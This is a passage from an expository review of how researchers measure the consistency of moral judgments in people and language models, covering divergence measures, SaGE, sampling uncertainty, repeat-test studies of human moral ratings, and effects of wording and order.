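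*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* measures "structural consistency" in language models as the share of ten variants that get the most common verdict, but in people as the share of pairs that match. The models' average is 0.87 at temperature 0.7. The same answers would give a pairwise agreement of about 0.75 to 0.86, depending on how the verdicts were split in each scenario. Comparing the two groups requires converting the models' score to pairwise agreement, which can't be done without the individual answers.

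### Comparing whole distributions

If a researcher has many answers to each version, she can compare the two distributions of answers instead of two single verdicts. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions and $M$ their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the respondent who recommends layoffs 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other, the result is 0.014. Like the excess of flips, it shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.10 for the same respondent and is easier to interpret.

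These distances also need a noise floor, because two small samples from the same distribution rarely look identical. A study from outside moral psychology, *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), provides one by comparing human annotators with each other. The total variation distance between the labels of a group of models and those of the annotators was 0.49, only slightly more than the average distance of 0.45 between subsets of the annotators.

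The divergence can separate inconsistency from indecision, while a flip rate mixes them together. For example, two models might each recommend layoffs in half of their replies overall. The first is undecided and recommends them half the time with either wording. The second is inconsistent and always recommends them for "50 employees" but never for "fifty staff members". The first model flips on half of all pairs, but its divergence is 0 because the wording doesn't change how often it recommends layoffs. The second model has a divergence of 1.

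Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built their consistency score on this idea. They gave 28 language models 1,367 moral scenarios, each in six question forms, and sampled several replies to every form at temperature 1. The score is one minus the divergence, generalized to more than two distributions. They also report the average entropy of the replies to each form, which measures indecision. It is 0 when a model always gives the same answer to the same form and, with two options, highest when the replies are split evenly. A model with low consistency and low entropy gives nearly the same answer each time it sees a given form, but its answer changes between forms. The six forms changed the answer format but not the scenario, so the scores don't measure structural consistency, but the same calculation would work for surface pairs.

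Researchers also use the divergence on ratings, because very different sets of ratings can have the same average. A model that rates every action 3 out of 5 has the same mean as one that rates half of them 1 and half 5. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gives this reason for using the divergence to compare a model's ratings with its open-ended answers.

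However, the divergence does not measure how far ratings move along a scale. Moving every rating from 1 to 2 gives a divergence of 1, and so does moving every rating from 1 to 5. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) measured how emotional content shifted models' moral ratings and then compared the shifts between models. The average divergence was 0.41 for negative emotions and 0.32 for positive ones, and the paper infers that negative emotions are the stronger signal. These figures show only that the models differed more from one another in their reactions to negative emotions. Determining whether negative emotions also moved the ratings further would require the average size of the shifts.

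### Scoring free text with SaGE

Many replies from chatbots contain no verdict to count. *SaGE*, the 2024 work by Bonagiri and colleagues, tries to measure the consistency of open-ended moral answers. It now belongs to the history of the field, as its eleven models include GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, but it shows how such a measure works. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes five paraphrases of a moral question.
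2. The model under test answers each one.
3. A language model condenses each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about how people should behave.
4. Another program turns each rule into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers. The rules become the points of a graph, and the line between two points carries the distance between their embeddings.
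5. A formula turns the graph into a score, where higher means more consistent.

The formula gives each rule a weight $w_i$, its share of all the distances in the graph. It computes the entropy of these weights, multiplies it by the average distance $\lambda$ between rules, and rescales:

$$\mathrm{SaGE} = 1 - \lambda \cdot \frac{-\sum_i w_i \log w_i}{\log n}$$

The paper's equations use similarity where this version uses distance. Taken literally, with the minus sign that entropy requires, those equations would give five identical rules a score of −0.25 and five completely unrelated rules a score of 0.75, the opposite of the intended ranking. With distance, five identical rules score 1 and five completely unrelated rules score 0.

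Suppose four rules are identical and the fifth is at a distance of 1 from each of them. The average distance is 0.4, the fifth rule carries half the total weight, and SaGE is about 0.66. Six of the ten pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 0.60. The entropy term makes only a modest difference here. When all the rules are about equally far apart, it makes almost no difference, and SaGE is close to the average similarity.

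Bonagiri and colleagues applied the procedure to 10,000 questions from an existing collection of moral prompts, or 50,000 with paraphrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers scored highest, at 0.681, and GPT-4's scored 0.641, though the researchers tested both models on only a tenth of the questions because their access was limited. When they scored the rules of thumb instead of the answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 0.478 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 came first with 0.575. Because the ranking changes this much with the text being compared, it is weak evidence that one model is more consistent than another.

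To validate the measure, annotators judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, using 500 items. SaGE on rules of thumb correlated with their judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore, an established measure of similar meaning, and 0.41 for BLEU, which counts shared words. A correlation of 0.59 still leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the human judgments unexplained. An embedding may also place answers with opposite verdicts close together when they share nearly all their content, as "You should dismiss workers to save the company" and "You should not dismiss workers to save the company" do.

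The paper also tested temperature. Raising it made a model less consistent when answering the identical question five times, but hardly changed its consistency across five paraphrases. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model that sampling settings can't fix. Paraphrasing may instead have already lowered the scores so far that additional randomness made little difference. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to verdicts, since two answers can differ in content and still recommend the same action.

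### Ratings that nearly match

When the verdict is a rating from 1 to 7, exact agreement is a harsh standard, because few people would call a move from 5 to 6 a change of mind. Researchers can instead use a tolerance band, counting two ratings as the same if they differ by at most one point. This also raises accidental agreement, from 14% to 39% for two ratings picked at random. Researchers should choose the band's width before seeing the data, since widening it never lowers the score.

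Another option is the intraclass correlation, which for surface pairs is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between versions of the same scenario. It has two forms, which can give different scores. Suppose a respondent rates three scenarios 2, 4 and 6 in one wording and 3, 5 and 7 in the other. The form that measures only whether the ratings rise and fall together gives 1, while the form that requires the ratings to match gives 0.89, because every rating is one point higher in the second wording. For the same ratings, exact agreement is 0% and agreement within one point is 100%. The form that requires matching ratings is better for structural consistency, preferably reported with the mean shift, which here is one point.

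Intraclass correlations share a weakness with kappa. If all the scenarios are about equally bad, their ratings vary little, and even small differences in ratings between versions produce a low value. A researcher can raise the value by adding a few scenarios that everyone finds outrageous, even if no one answers more consistently.

### How much evidence do the answers contain?

Because a model can produce thousands of answers quickly, it is easy to overstate how precise a score is. Fifty answers about one scenario provide a lot of information about that scenario but very little about others. Miller points out that treating every answer as independent gives the wrong margin of error when several answers belong to the same question. In his analysis of three ordinary benchmarks with related questions, the correct standard error (a measure of the uncertainty of an average) was up to three times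 the one calculated by assuming independence.

The design effect measures how much information is lost when answers in the same group are correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as $1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of answers per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With 20 scenarios, 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 39 independent ones.

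A practical remedy is to resample whole scenarios, as Chandrahas's library does with groups of related answers. The researcher draws scenarios at random, with replacement, until she has as many as she started with, and keeps all the versions and repeated answers for each one. She computes the score for this new set, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. She has to resample scenarios rather than pairs because pairs from the same scenario are related. For instance, the twelve single-feature pairs in the eight-version layoff example all describe the same layoff. In a study of people, she should also resample respondents, since they are another source of variation.

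Even this range is too narrow when there are few scenarios. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections. It says that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* has this problem because it uses only fifteen base cases.

Repeating the same calls helps only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a handful of repeats, adding new scenarios helps more.

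People give far fewer answers than models do, which limits what we can conclude about any one person. Each participant in *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* judged four pairs, so their score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. If everyone had the same 85% chance of giving matching answers on any pair, 52% of them would score 1, 37% would score 0.75 and about 11% would score 0.50 or less. Two people drawn at random would have different scores more often than not, even though they are equally consistent. For someone who matches on all four pairs, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 1. With 40 matches out of 40, it would start at 0.91.

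Averaging over many people solves part of the problem. With 300 participants who answer independently, the standard error of the group's average is only about one percentage point. But if all 300 judge the same four pairs, the average is precise for those four pairs and gives little evidence of how the participants would judge other pairs.

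## How consistent are people when a moral question is repeated or reworded?

To measure how much people's answers to a moral question vary when nothing about it changes, a researcher has to ask it twice, far enough apart for respondents to forget their first answer. Psychologists have rarely done this. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) identifies only one earlier study that addressed the issue directly.

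### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people online, most of them British, and gave them six sacrificial dilemmas. In these stories, someone can cause one person's death so that five others live. Participants rated whether the agent should do it, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labeled "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again. The analysis covers the 288 people who came back and passed an attention check both times.

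In the repeated dilemmas, the researchers gave the characters new names, matched for gender, ethnicity and length, to make the stories harder to recognize. Technically, then, each dilemma and its repeat form a surface pair. The new names probably had little effect, but no group saw the original names both times, so the study can't separate that effect from ordinary instability.

On average, 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points. Only 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and about 11% more moved onto or off "Neither". Consistency is therefore 0.51 if ratings must match exactly, 0.75 if they only need to give the same verdict ("should", "should not" or "neither"), and 0.86 if only a full reversal counts as a change. Reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

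The reversals were spread across many participants. Forty-six percent of people reversed none of their six verdicts, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, those shares would be roughly 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. People therefore differ a little in how consistent they are, but chance alone would produce most of the variation in how many verdicts they reversed.

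Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then tested several explanations. The difficulty of sacrificial dilemmas did not seem to explain the changes, because the correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66, within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 that other researchers had found when they repeated questionnaires about morality. Growing confidence did not seem to have pushed ratings toward the ends of the scale either, since only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint were moves toward the extreme.

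The most important possible explanation is that people thought about the cases and changed their minds for a reason, which would not be a fault. A change of that kind should last, so the researchers brought back 241 of the participants for a third session. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of a reversal between the second and third. Undecided people would show the same pattern, because someone whose chance of answering "should" is close to one-half will keep switching. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who changed. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that such self-reports are weak evidence, but nothing they measured suggests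 that reasons explain most of the changes.

### Why averages look steadier than verdicts

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues drew a more positive conclusion in the earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017). They had 122 adults answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between each person's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, which the researchers took as a sign of strong consistency.

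A correlation between averages can be high even when many individual verdicts change. Suppose a woman judges the same five dilemmas in two sessions. She approves of the killing only in dilemmas 1 and 2 in the first session, and only in dilemmas 4 and 5 in the second. Her average is 0.4 both times, although four of her five verdicts have flipped. The correlation also stays the same if everyone becomes harsher by the same amount.

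Even when answers don't cancel so neatly, averaging removes much of the noise. Suppose that the dilemmas are interchangeable, that half of all answers are yes, and that any two verdicts by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$ across the group. The correlation between averages of $k$ verdicts is then

$$r = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

and single verdicts flip at a rate of $(1-\rho)/2$. With five dilemmas, $r = 0.66$ requires a $\rho$ of only 0.28, which means that 36% of verdicts flip. If people answered 32 dilemmas just as unsteadily, their averages would correlate at 0.93. The true flip rate in this study was probably below 36%, because people also have settled views about particular dilemmas, which this simple model leaves out. But the correlation alone can't tell us.

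Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that their 0.66 replicates this result. It is weaker evidence of replication than it seems, because 0.66 is the average of six correlations, one for each dilemma, rather than a correlation between people's averages. Averages over many cases work well for ranking people from most to least utilitarian, and Helzer and colleagues found near-perfect consistency in later experiments that combined many judgments. The flip rate is the measure to use for whether a person would give the same verdict again on a single case, such as one layoff.

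### One kidney, two patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic decision, asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of these pairs recurred in every session, up to ten times over two weeks. The researchers changed only how these six were presented, swapping the patients left and right and shuffling the list of their features.

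In the larger of the two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze. On average, they picked their most frequent choice of patient at least 99% of the time in three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial pairs. These percentages are higher than the rate at which two answers from the same person would match. The averages and spread of these percentages imply that two answers by the same person to a controversial pair would differ roughly 20% of the time.

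Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on which pair of patients they were comparing. They did so least when nearly every feature favored the same patient. Here too, the measure understates how often two of a person's answers to the same question differ.

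The instability seems to come mainly from close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to features such as years of life gained, then used those weights to score both patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, participants' answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores).

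The human noise floor can therefore range from about 1% for an easy case to 20% or more for a hard one. A researcher who measured the floor on easy cases and the flip rate on hard ones would blame the wording for a difference that comes from difficulty. The floor also depends on the time between answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between the models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart. A floor measured over two weeks may be too high for surface pairs that people answer within minutes.

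The human score of about 0.85 in *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* corresponds to a flip rate of 15%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a similar rate when they changed only the names in their dilemmas, with 14% of verdicts reversing within a week. Measuring how much of the 15% comes from wording would require repeating the same workplace dilemmas unchanged, at the same interval.

### When the question changes

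Several experiments have kept the scenario fixed and reworded the question. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014), which presents a standard set of dilemmas, reviews some of them. In one, 740 American adults rated fifteen short stories on a nine-point scale of disapproval. Each participant used one word for all the stories. The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap was about a third of a point, and the choice of word accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings. Adding "morally" before the word lowered the average by a fifth of a point.

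Most of the differences came from stories about taboo acts without a victim, such as incest between siblings, and stories about disgusting eating habits. The eating habits scored 4.10 when the question used "inappropriate" and 3.41 when it used "forbidden". The researchers found no effect of wording in stories about deceit or drunk driving, and in the taboo and disgust stories no change of word moved the average across the midpoint. They concluded that wording does not undermine research on moral judgment. That is reasonable for averages, but some people might still have switched sides if the word had been different.

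"Wrong," "inappropriate," "forbidden" and "blameworthy" have different meanings. Someone can do wrong without being blameworthy if she couldn't have known better, and no rule forbids eating sloppily at home. A person who calls that inappropriate but not forbidden has answered both questions correctly by her own standards.

In a later experiment, 660 people each answered six questions about sacrificial dilemmas: whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. They judged the sacrifice more harshly on the last two questions than on the other four, which is unsurprising because an act can be acceptable without being the best one available. The researchers also varied whether the act was legal. People judged it more harshly on every question when told that it carried a four-year jail sentence, but the effect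 was largest for "impermissible" (3.1% of the variation in ratings, compared with 1.5% to 1.8% for the other wordings). This difference is plausible because "impermissible" has a legal sense that "wrong" lacks. The evidence for it is thin, though, because it appeared when the researchers grouped the answers by participant but not when they grouped them by dilemma.

*Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* points out that many studies ask whether an act is "appropriate", which could mean either permissible or required. Two people who agree that the agent may divert the trolley but doesn't have to could therefore give different answers.

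Reworded questions differ most when one asks for an evaluation and the other for a decision. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) had 240 students answer both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about fifteen moral dilemmas involving a sacrifice. The students accepted the sacrifice in 43% of answers to the first question and 51% of answers to the second. On nine dilemmas with no moral content, such as whether to repair an old television or buy a new one for the same price, the two questions produced the same results.

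Whether more people called the sacrifice acceptable or said they would carry it out depended on the victim. When the victim was a stranger, 50% called the sacrifice acceptable and 58% said they would carry it out. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, 38% called it acceptable and 30% said they would do it. A person can believe that sacrificing her brother would be justified and also know that she wouldn't do it. If the two questions asked the same thing, it would be hard to explain why the victim's relationship to the respondent reversed the gap between the answers.

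*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that other comparisons of these two questions have found inconsistent overall effects. Differences are clearer when researchers use the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. People gave more weight to norms when they judged an act, and had a stronger preference for inaction when they said what they would do. In a standard sacrificial dilemma, both tendencies count against killing the one person. Changing the question could therefore weaken one tendency and strengthen the other, with little change in how many people favor the killing. This may explain why simple comparisons disagree.

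None of these experiments measured structural consistency, because each one changed what respondents had to decide. Respondents could therefore give different answers without changing their opinions.

### Comparing groups and comparing a person with herself

A researcher can test a change of wording by giving each version to a different group or by giving both versions to the same people. Only the second method shows directly whether an individual's answer changes.

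Suppose 60% of one group recommends layoffs for "50 employees" and 50% of another does so for "fifty staff members". If the groups are otherwise alike, how many people would give different verdicts to the two versions? Here are the smallest and largest numbers, out of 100 people, that fit those percentages:

| | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in both versions | 50 | 10 |
| Layoffs only for "50 employees" | 10 | 50 |
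| Layoffs only for "fifty staff members" | 0 | 40 |
| Jobs kept in both versions | 40 | 0 |
| People who flip | 10 | 90 |

The ten-point difference means that at least 10% would flip, but the figure could be as high as 90%. In general, if the two shares are $a$ and $b$, the flip rate lies between $|a-b|$ and the smaller of $a+b$ and $2-a-b$. If the two groups gave identical results, there could be no flips, or many that cancel out. The lower bound is also uncertain because, with 100 people in each group, a ten-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could have produced much of it.

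The same limit applies whenever a paper gives only averages. Tassy and colleagues collected both answers from every student, but their overall percentages show only that at least 8% of the answers differed. Their separate results for each version of the dilemmas raise the minimum to about 9%, because answers shifted in the opposite direction in the versions with close relatives.

Asking each person both versions reveals the flips directly. The trouble is that people remember their first answers and may simply repeat them. A manager who notices that she now leans the other way may also stick to her original verdict so as not to look inconsistent. Both would make her seem steadier than she is. (Tassy and colleagues told students not to go back and change earlier answers, but nobody can instruct people to forget them.)

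Researchers reduce this problem by hiding the repeats. In the kidney studies, the six recurring pairs were scattered among dozens of others, and each patient could appear on either side of the screen. A delay between repeats also helps, but the longer it is, the more time people have to actually change their minds.

A better design uses both methods. One group reads the "50 employees" version twice, another reads the "fifty staff members" version twice, and two more groups read one of each, in opposite orders because the version read first can influence the second verdict. The first two groups give the noise floor and the other two give the flip rate, with the same interval between readings and similar opportunities to remember. People can still repeat answers they remember, which would shrink the difference between the two rates, so finding no difference would be less convincing than finding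 one.

### Careless answers

Psychologists who write long questionnaires also use pairs of nearly identical items to detect careless answers. A personality test might include "I enjoy large parties" near the beginning and "I like going to big parties" fifty items later. Someone who strongly agrees with one and strongly disagrees with the other probably wasn't reading. Researchers count these mismatches across many pairs, or correlate a person's answers to the first item in each pair with their answers to the second, and may exclude anyone who scores poorly. They can use pairs with opposite meanings to detect people who tick "agree" for every item, since those people would pass a test made only of near-duplicates.

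This procedure is almost the same as the one for structural consistency, but the researcher draws a different conclusion from a low score. Someone who gives matching verdicts on half of her surface pairs may be sensitive to wording, undecided about the cases, or answering at random to get paid. Researchers can't tell which from the score. Excluding everyone who scores badly wouldn't solve this, because it would also remove the people whom wording does affect. Separate questions unrelated to morality are a better way to identify careless respondents.

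Carelessness can account for a good deal of inconsistency. Of the 461 people Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited, 67 (about 15%) failed the attention check in the first session. If 15% of a sample chose at random between two verdicts, they alone would add 7.5 percentage points to the flip rate. Failing one check doesn't prove that a person answers everything at random, so this calculation only illustrates the risk.

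The kidney studies suggest that carelessness explains little of the inconsistency among people who pass such checks. Boerstler and colleagues' participants chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on easy pairs. Random clicks would select the other patient half the time, so people can have clicked at random on no more than about 2% of those trials. That is far too little to explain departures of 12% to 14% on controversial pairs, unless people gave up whenever a decision became difficult. Their response times suggest that they didn't. On one controversial pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others, and the other two pairs showed the same pattern. The software also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, so accidental clicks don't explain much either.

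### What about plain synonyms?

Very little of this evidence concerns changes like the one from "50 employees" to "50 staff members". The repeat studies changed names or layout and had no comparison group that saw identical text. The question-wording experiments used words with different meanings. Christensen and colleagues cite a finding that people lean toward inaction when a dilemma uses "kill" and toward action when it uses "save", but those verbs describe different parts of the outcome. The switch from "will" to "100% chance" may have changed what readers believed would happen. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* changes two features at once in its main surface pair.

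It is hard to find experiments that replace a single word in a moral scenario with a synonym, check that readers understand both versions alike, and compare the rate of changed verdicts with the rate for unchanged text. Small effects would also be easy to miss, because a slight shift in the probability of a verdict barely changes how often people reverse it, and 20% of verdicts on a difficult case may already reverse when the wording stays the same. Comparing the average verdicts of two large groups, each reading one version, would detect such effects better, provided that the synonym moved most people in the same direction.

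## Does the order of information or the way numbers are written change moral verdicts?

"Order" can refer to the sentences inside a case, to the cases a respondent judges one after another, or to the answers she chooses between. Studies sometimes change two of these together. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test that gives a model two short accounts of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and asks for the number of the worse one. Swapping the accounts changes which case the model reads first and also which answer comes first, so either could explain a changed verdict. (The test includes both orders of every pair to even out such effects.)

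### Intention first or outcome first

In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) tested whether people judge someone differently depending on which they learn last, his belief or the outcome of his action. In their storehouse scenario, Steve puts a box of cans on the top shelf while Nathan works below. Steve believes the shelf will break, but it holds and Nathan is fine.

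They analyzed ratings from 37 French speakers aged 18 to 25, who each judged 64 stories of this kind. The stories varied in whether the agent expected harm and whether harm happened. Each story's background appeared alone on a screen for 12 seconds, then with the first of these two facts for five seconds, then with both for another five. The text then disappeared, and participants had four seconds to give the agent between 0 and 6 "punishment tokens".

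When the agent expected harm but caused none, the average punishment was 3.31 tokens if his belief came last and 3.02 if the harmless outcome came last. When he caused harm by accident, the average was 1.50 if the injury came last and 1.32 if his innocent belief came last, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Order had no clear effect when he expected harm and caused it, or expected no harm and caused none.

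Information counted for more when it came last, which is called a recency effect. The agent's intention accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings when it came first and 76% when it came last. The outcome accounted for 8% when it came first and 14% when it came last. Intention mattered far more than outcome in either order.

The procedure may have favored whatever information came last, since participants had to answer quickly and could not look back at the text. To put the outcome first, the researchers also had to change the tense, from "thinks that the shelf will break" to "thought that the shelf would break". Because each participant rated only one version of a given story, the study shows how far average ratings moved (at most 0.29 on a scale six points long) but not how many people would have changed their verdict.

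Earlier information sometimes has more influence than later information. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) recounts a 1946 experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a list of words describing a person. Their impressions depended more on the early words, a primacy effect. As evidence of recency, Leloup and colleagues cite a mock trial in which judges convicted less often when an independent eyewitness for the defense testified last. If sentence order can push verdicts in either direction, its effects may cancel out in an average over many scenarios.

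### Asking about wrongness before punishment

In a second experiment, Leloup and colleagues kept the sentences in the same order and changed the order of the questions. Sixty-two people judged 32 stories on one question, then 32 different stories on the other. One group started by judging how wrong the agent's behavior was, and the other by judging how much it should be punished.

People who judged wrongness first gave lower punishment ratings for accidental harm, averaging 1.59 compared with 2.36 for those who judged punishment first. Wrongness ratings were about the same in both groups. Fatigue or practice is therefore an unlikely explanation, since either should have affected both questions.

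Leloup and colleagues propose that the wrongness question draws attention to intention, and that people keep focusing on it when they judge punishment, where it is less clear what should count. Consistent with this, intention explained 54% of the variation in ratings when the punishment question came first and 74% when it came second, while outcome's share fell from 21% to 9%. The account fits the results for attempted harm less well, since they expected a clear change there and did not find one.

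The 0.77-point shift for accidental harm is more than twice the largest shift in the first experiment. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it suggests that the judgments a person has just made can affect her verdict more than the order of the sentences she is reading.

### Judging one case after another

The best-known order effects involve the trolley problem. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Push, he stops it by shoving a person off a footbridge into its path. In Drop, he pulls a lever that drops the person through a trapdoor. Most people find Switch easier to accept than Push.

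Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of such cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

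| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The average rating for Switch changed the most, shifting a full point from slightly good to slightly bad. People were also less likely to give Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first (24%) than when Push came first (45%).

Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the trolley problem or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. There were enough participants to detect even a small difference between philosophers and other academics, but comparisons among types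 of philosopher were less sensitive because the groups were smaller. For example, only 99 participants specialized in ethics.

The same people also answered two problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about lives saved and the other about deaths. Order also affected these answers, with responses to the second problem moving toward those people typically gave to the first problem's wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against the view that people simply read "200" as "at least 200", because each problem was worded the same whether it came first or second.

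### Can an earlier case be a reason?

A sequence effect isn't clearly a failure of structural consistency. The text of Switch stays the same, but a person who has just condemned pushing someone can compare the two cases. If she can find no relevant difference between pushing a man into the boxcar's path and steering the boxcar into him, treating like cases alike requires her to condemn both. Someone who reads Switch first hasn't yet had a reason to consider that argument.

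The philosophers Campbell and Kumar call this consistency reasoning and cite order effects as evidence that it changes people's minds. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that the experiments never tested for it and that there are other explanations. People might treat the first case as evidence and update their beliefs, or it might draw their attention to a causal structure, such as the path from the agent's act to the victim's death, which they then notice in the second case. Rehren and Blunden add that the effect in the 2012 study was small, about half a point on the seven-point scale. The 2015 shift was a full point, so it is harder to dismiss as small.

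Consistency reasoning can justify a different verdict when a person gives it, but less well once she has read both cases, because both groups then have the same information and can use any argument that connects Push to Switch. A question asked at the end is therefore more revealing than the ratings. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Among those who saw Push first, 46% endorsed it. In the larger 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not replicate.

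Researchers could easily extend these experiments by letting people revise both ratings at the end. If the groups then agreed, the order effect would have come from answering before seeing the second case. If they still disagreed, the order would have had a lasting effect that the facts could not justify.

When two versions of a scenario differ only in wording or number format, an effect of order can be mistaken for an effect of that difference. If the "50 employees" version always follows a story about a cruel employer and the "fifty staff members" version never does, the earlier story could cause a difference in verdicts that seems to come from the wording or number format.

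### How order can affect a language model

Most language models that generate text process it from left to right, so a model's internal representation of a word can reflect the words before it but not those after it. In the layoff case, the representation of the sentence about cash can reflect the 50 jobs at risk only if the workers are mentioned first. When the model writes its verdict, it can use every sentence in either version, but its representations of those sentences differ depending on their order.

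A model can represent two texts differently and still give the same answer to both, as Tao (2026) shows in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*. Tao gave sixteen small models arithmetic puzzles with the rules shuffled into fifty orders. The models that solved more puzzles tended to represent the different orders more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. These correlations do not show that keeping track of order improves reasoning, and the weakest became inconclusive after adjustment for model size.

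The order of information once had a large effect on language models' logical reasoning. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles made of rules such as "If A then B", whose order doesn't affect the correct answer. When twelve rules were listed in the order the proof uses them, GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.5% of the puzzles and Google's PaLM 2-L solved 88%. When the order was unrelated to the proof, they solved 82% and 65.5%. The models tended to apply rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often made up a fact that let them use it.

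Chen and colleagues also reordered 220 school mathematics problems, which reduced GPT-4 Turbo's score from 94% to 85%. This drop overstates the effect of a typical reordering, because they searched for orders that made a model fail. Some of the new versions are also harder for anyone to follow. In one, Thomas withdraws money, spends half of what remains after he gets home, triples the rest and changes it into smaller bills. The text mentions only after all this that he lost ten bills on the way home.

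More recent results are mixed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) used puzzles about people standing in a line, with statements such as "James is in front of Andrew". Shuffling the statements and the list of names changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting every statement in the form "Andrew is behind James" lowered accuracy by another 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5.

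Individual verdicts can change even when overall accuracy barely does, though. When Jiang and Zhai combined shuffling with some rewriting, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on one version and 72% on the other, but on a third of the pairs it got exactly one of the two right. Some of those differences would have occurred even with identical text, because the models' answers were partly random.

GPT-5.4 was much more consistent when it reasoned before answering. On puzzles with up to 1,024 people, it gave matching answers to 79% of pairs without reasoning and 99% with high reasoning effort. In a separate set with 2,048 people, where the rewriting also followed a different pattern, only 67% matched at high effort.

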